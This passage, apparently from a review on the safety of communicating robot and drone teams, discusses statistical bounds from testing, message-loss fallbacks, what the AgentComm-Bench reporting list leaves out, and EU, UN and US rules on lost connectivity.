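Test flights on real hardware are probably not independent. Flights on the same afternoon share antennas, settings and other users of the channel, and a single transmitter fault can affect all of them. If a team makes 20 independent flights over four sessions, the bound is 14%. But if the state of the radios in each session decides whether the drones are in danger, there are only four independent trials, and the bound is 53%. The right figure is probably between the two, so papers should report the number of sessions as well as the number of flights.

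Simulated runs can also share causes. Bansal and Gangwani ran 29,700 simulations for AgentComm-Bench but reused the same 30 random seeds in every condition. This makes comparisons between methods fairer, but if the seed determines the starting layout, each task has only 30 layouts, and the runs would never test a dangerous layout outside that set.

Converting a rate per trial to a rate per hour also requires knowing how long each trial lasted. If Robust MADER's 17 flights lasted a minute each, the bound is about 10.6 collisions per hour. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, suggests an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because most collisions kill nobody. Demonstrating the target through test driving alone would take 30 million hours without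 a death, or 1,000 vehicles running day and night for 3.4 years.

The conversion also depends on how dangerous each trial is. Ten drones that all cross the middle of a circle may have more encounters in a minute than delivery drones have in an hour, so counting encounters is better. If the collision risk is at most 3% per encounter, drones that have ten encounters an hour would average at most 0.3 collisions per hour.

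### How to state a conditional claim

Since direct testing can't reach such low rates, a safety claim has to rely partly on conditions that someone can check. For a small team of ground robots, it could read:

*Five robots drive at no more than 1.5 metres per second. Each broadcasts its position 20 times a second on a channel that nobody else uses. A robot brakes, and stops within 0.3 metres, once its information about any neighbour is more than 0.2 seconds old. If the link between two robots fails in both directions, and they were at least 1.7 metres apart at the last position measurement that got through, they stay at least 0.5 metres apart for a silence of up to ten minutes.*

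The maximum message age determines when the fallback starts, and the longest gap in communication determines how long the fallback must remain safe. A ground robot can stand still for ten minutes, but a hovering drone may run out of battery in that time. Speed matters because the faster a robot moves, the larger the position error an old message causes. The claim includes the number of robots and their message rate because a sixth robot, or a video stream on the same channel, could delay every message.

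An age limit can be converted into a number of lost messages. If a robot sends a message every T seconds with latency L, and k messages in a row fail to arrive, the receiver's information reaches an age of

L + (k + 1) × T

With T = 50 milliseconds and L = 20 milliseconds, two losses in a row bring the age to 170 milliseconds and three bring it to 220, which triggers the brakes. If 1% of messages fail independently, three or more losses in a row occur about once in 14 hours on one link. Five robots have 20 one-way links between them, so one of the robots would brake about every 42 minutes. At 10% loss, one would brake about every 3 seconds. The safety claim would still be true, but the team would hardly move, so a paper should report how often the fallback starts.

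### Checking the conditions during operation

The robots can check message age themselves if every message has a time stamp. In each control cycle, a robot compares the age of its oldest information about any neighbour with the limit. If the robots' clocks can differ by 20 milliseconds, the limit has to fall from 200 to 180 milliseconds.

Silence from an unknown robot is harder to detect. A robot can't compute the age of information it never received, so it wouldn't notice a new robot with a broken transmitter. The team needs a list of its members, control over which robots enter the area, or sensors that detect neighbours without the radio.

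The robots also need a rule for starting again. It is better to wait until the link has worked for a few seconds, because restarting after a single message would make them stop and start repeatedly on an intermittent link. The European Commission's rules for automated vehicles have a similar structure. A vehicle must detect when its operating conditions no longer hold and stop in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It may continue only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. At that braking limit, a stop from 50 km/h takes 3.5 seconds and 24 metres, and a vehicle that has lost its link must cover that distance without messages.

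Researchers can test the fallback by deliberately cutting the link, which produces evidence much faster than waiting for failures. If 100 cuts at difficult moments cause no collisions, the upper bound on collision risk is 3% per link failure. With one failure every 42 minutes, that means at most about 0.04 collisions per hour. This limit covers only collisions that follow a link failure, and it assumes the measured failure rate still holds when the robots are in use.

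### What AgentComm-Bench asks papers to report

Bansal and Gangwani recommend that papers on cooperating agents report five things:

1. Performance on a perfect channel.
2. The drop in performance under at least three impairments: packet loss of 20% and 50%, latency of 100 and 300 milliseconds, and one impairment chosen for the task.
3. A curve of performance against severity for at least one impairment.
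4. Whether the ranking of methods changes, if the paper compares three or more.
5. The number of bits sent per step.

If papers did this, readers could at least see which methods depend on a perfect channel. The curve is probably the most useful item for safety, because it can reveal a sudden failure between two test levels. In the benchmark's navigation task, performance declined gradually as bandwidth shrank but collapsed when agents went eight steps without fresh information.

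However, the list contains no measure of collisions. The drop in item 2 is the lost performance divided by the performance on a perfect channel. If collisions reduce a team's success rate from 99.9% to 99.0%, the drop is only 0.9%, although failures have increased tenfold. Applying the formula to the collision rate instead would mean dividing by zero if there were no collisions on the perfect channel. Papers should report the number of collisions and runs, and preferably how close the agents came to each other.

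A loss rate of 20% can also come from short or long bursts of lost messages. Bansal and Gangwani tested bursts, but their list doesn't include them. For safety, the longest gap between received messages and the share of time that information was older than the limit would be more useful than another average.

Bits per step is a poor measure of contention for the channel. One message of 12,800 bits and 100 messages of 128 bits have the same total, but the small messages need 100 turns on the channel. For readers to judge contention, papers would also have to report how many messages the team sends per second and what other devices are transmitting.

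The benchmark includes agents that don't communicate, but the list doesn't require them. These agents are the most robust by the measure in item 2, with a drop of zero, because they have no messages to lose. For safety, counting collisions with the radios off would show whether something other than communication keeps the robots apart. Laser scanners or a safety filter could have done this in some of the earlier robot experiments.

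### What regulators ask about lost communication

Research papers mostly study links that get worse, while official rules focus on links that fail completely. Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation, a manufacturer's safety analysis must cover loss of connectivity, and the approval authority must check scenarios with connectivity problems. Manufacturers may use simulation to supplement the physical tests but not to replace them.

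The most specific requirements are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), on cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. Some of these cars rely on sensors in the car park. The regulation lifts an earlier limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year and lists test scenarios, from which manufacturers select those relevant to their system:

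- The car must not start if the information from the car park is inadequate.
- While the car is driving, the tester interrupts the wireless signal and, if necessary, waits until the system treats the loss as permanent.
- The tester disconnects a sensor that the car needs for the path ahead.

None of the listed scenarios involves late messages or partial loss. At 30 km/h, a car travels 2.5 metres in 0.3 seconds, so a system could pass the test in which the link fails completely and still react too late when messages are delayed. The approval authority sets the pass criteria and can request further scenarios, so it could add a test with delayed messages.

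The European rules also contain little about vehicles that depend on each other. The 2022 regulation leaves out the format that platooning vehicles of different brands use to exchange data, because standardization was unfinished.

A draft UN regulation on automated driving counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries and organizations object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the regulation relies less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on safety management, monitoring in service and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the vehicle is safe. Manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible (UN News, 2026). A June 2026 proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)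 would make them document the limitations of each set of simulation tools, a requirement that would also benefit many papers on communicating agents.

The United States has only a proposed rule for drones that fly out of their operator's sight. The final version was still under review on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The proposal would require operators to ensure robust communications coverage, particularly for when the link fails (Inside Unmanned Systems, *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*).

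The proposal also makes position broadcasts part of collision avoidance. In some circumstances, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would have to give way to a drone. A drone that relies on these broadcasts can't detect an aircraft that isn't broadcasting, so avoiding a collision would depend on the pilot spotting the drone. Ryan notes that the aviation regulator reopened public comment on this part, and that government auditors later found gaps in the regulator's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

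US rules also allow better links than most research robots have. A rule in the Federal Register (2025) lets drone operators obtain temporary frequencies of their own to make control links reliable enough for controlled airspace. Assigned frequencies reduce contention, which a learned policy on shared Wi-Fi can only adapt to.

### Is this too much to ask of early research?

There is a strong argument against requiring radio tests in every paper. A group with a new way to combine messages may not own any robots, and *NSB2* (2026), which presents co-simulation software, describes physical testbeds as expensive, brittle and hard to adapt to different conditions. Requiring them would favor well-funded laboratories, and other groups might abandon good ideas before trying them.

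Researchers should not call an untested system safe, because they can make a narrower claim instead. For example, they can support the claim "Four simulated agents had no collisions in 100 runs with up to 20% independent message loss" without testing on robots. A paper that only compares two ways of combining messages doesn't need a safety claim.

Some of the missing tests take little computing time or setup. All 29,700 AgentComm-Bench simulations took about 3.5 minutes on one processor core, and adding bursts or switching off messages requires only a few more settings. *NSB2* connects existing programs to a network simulator and adds almost no delay or memory use of its own, although the network simulator still needs computing time.

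Limiting a safety claim to certain conditions works only if readers see those conditions. Many will read only the abstract, so an abstract that uses the word "safe" should also include the number of agents, their speed and the assumed communication channel.
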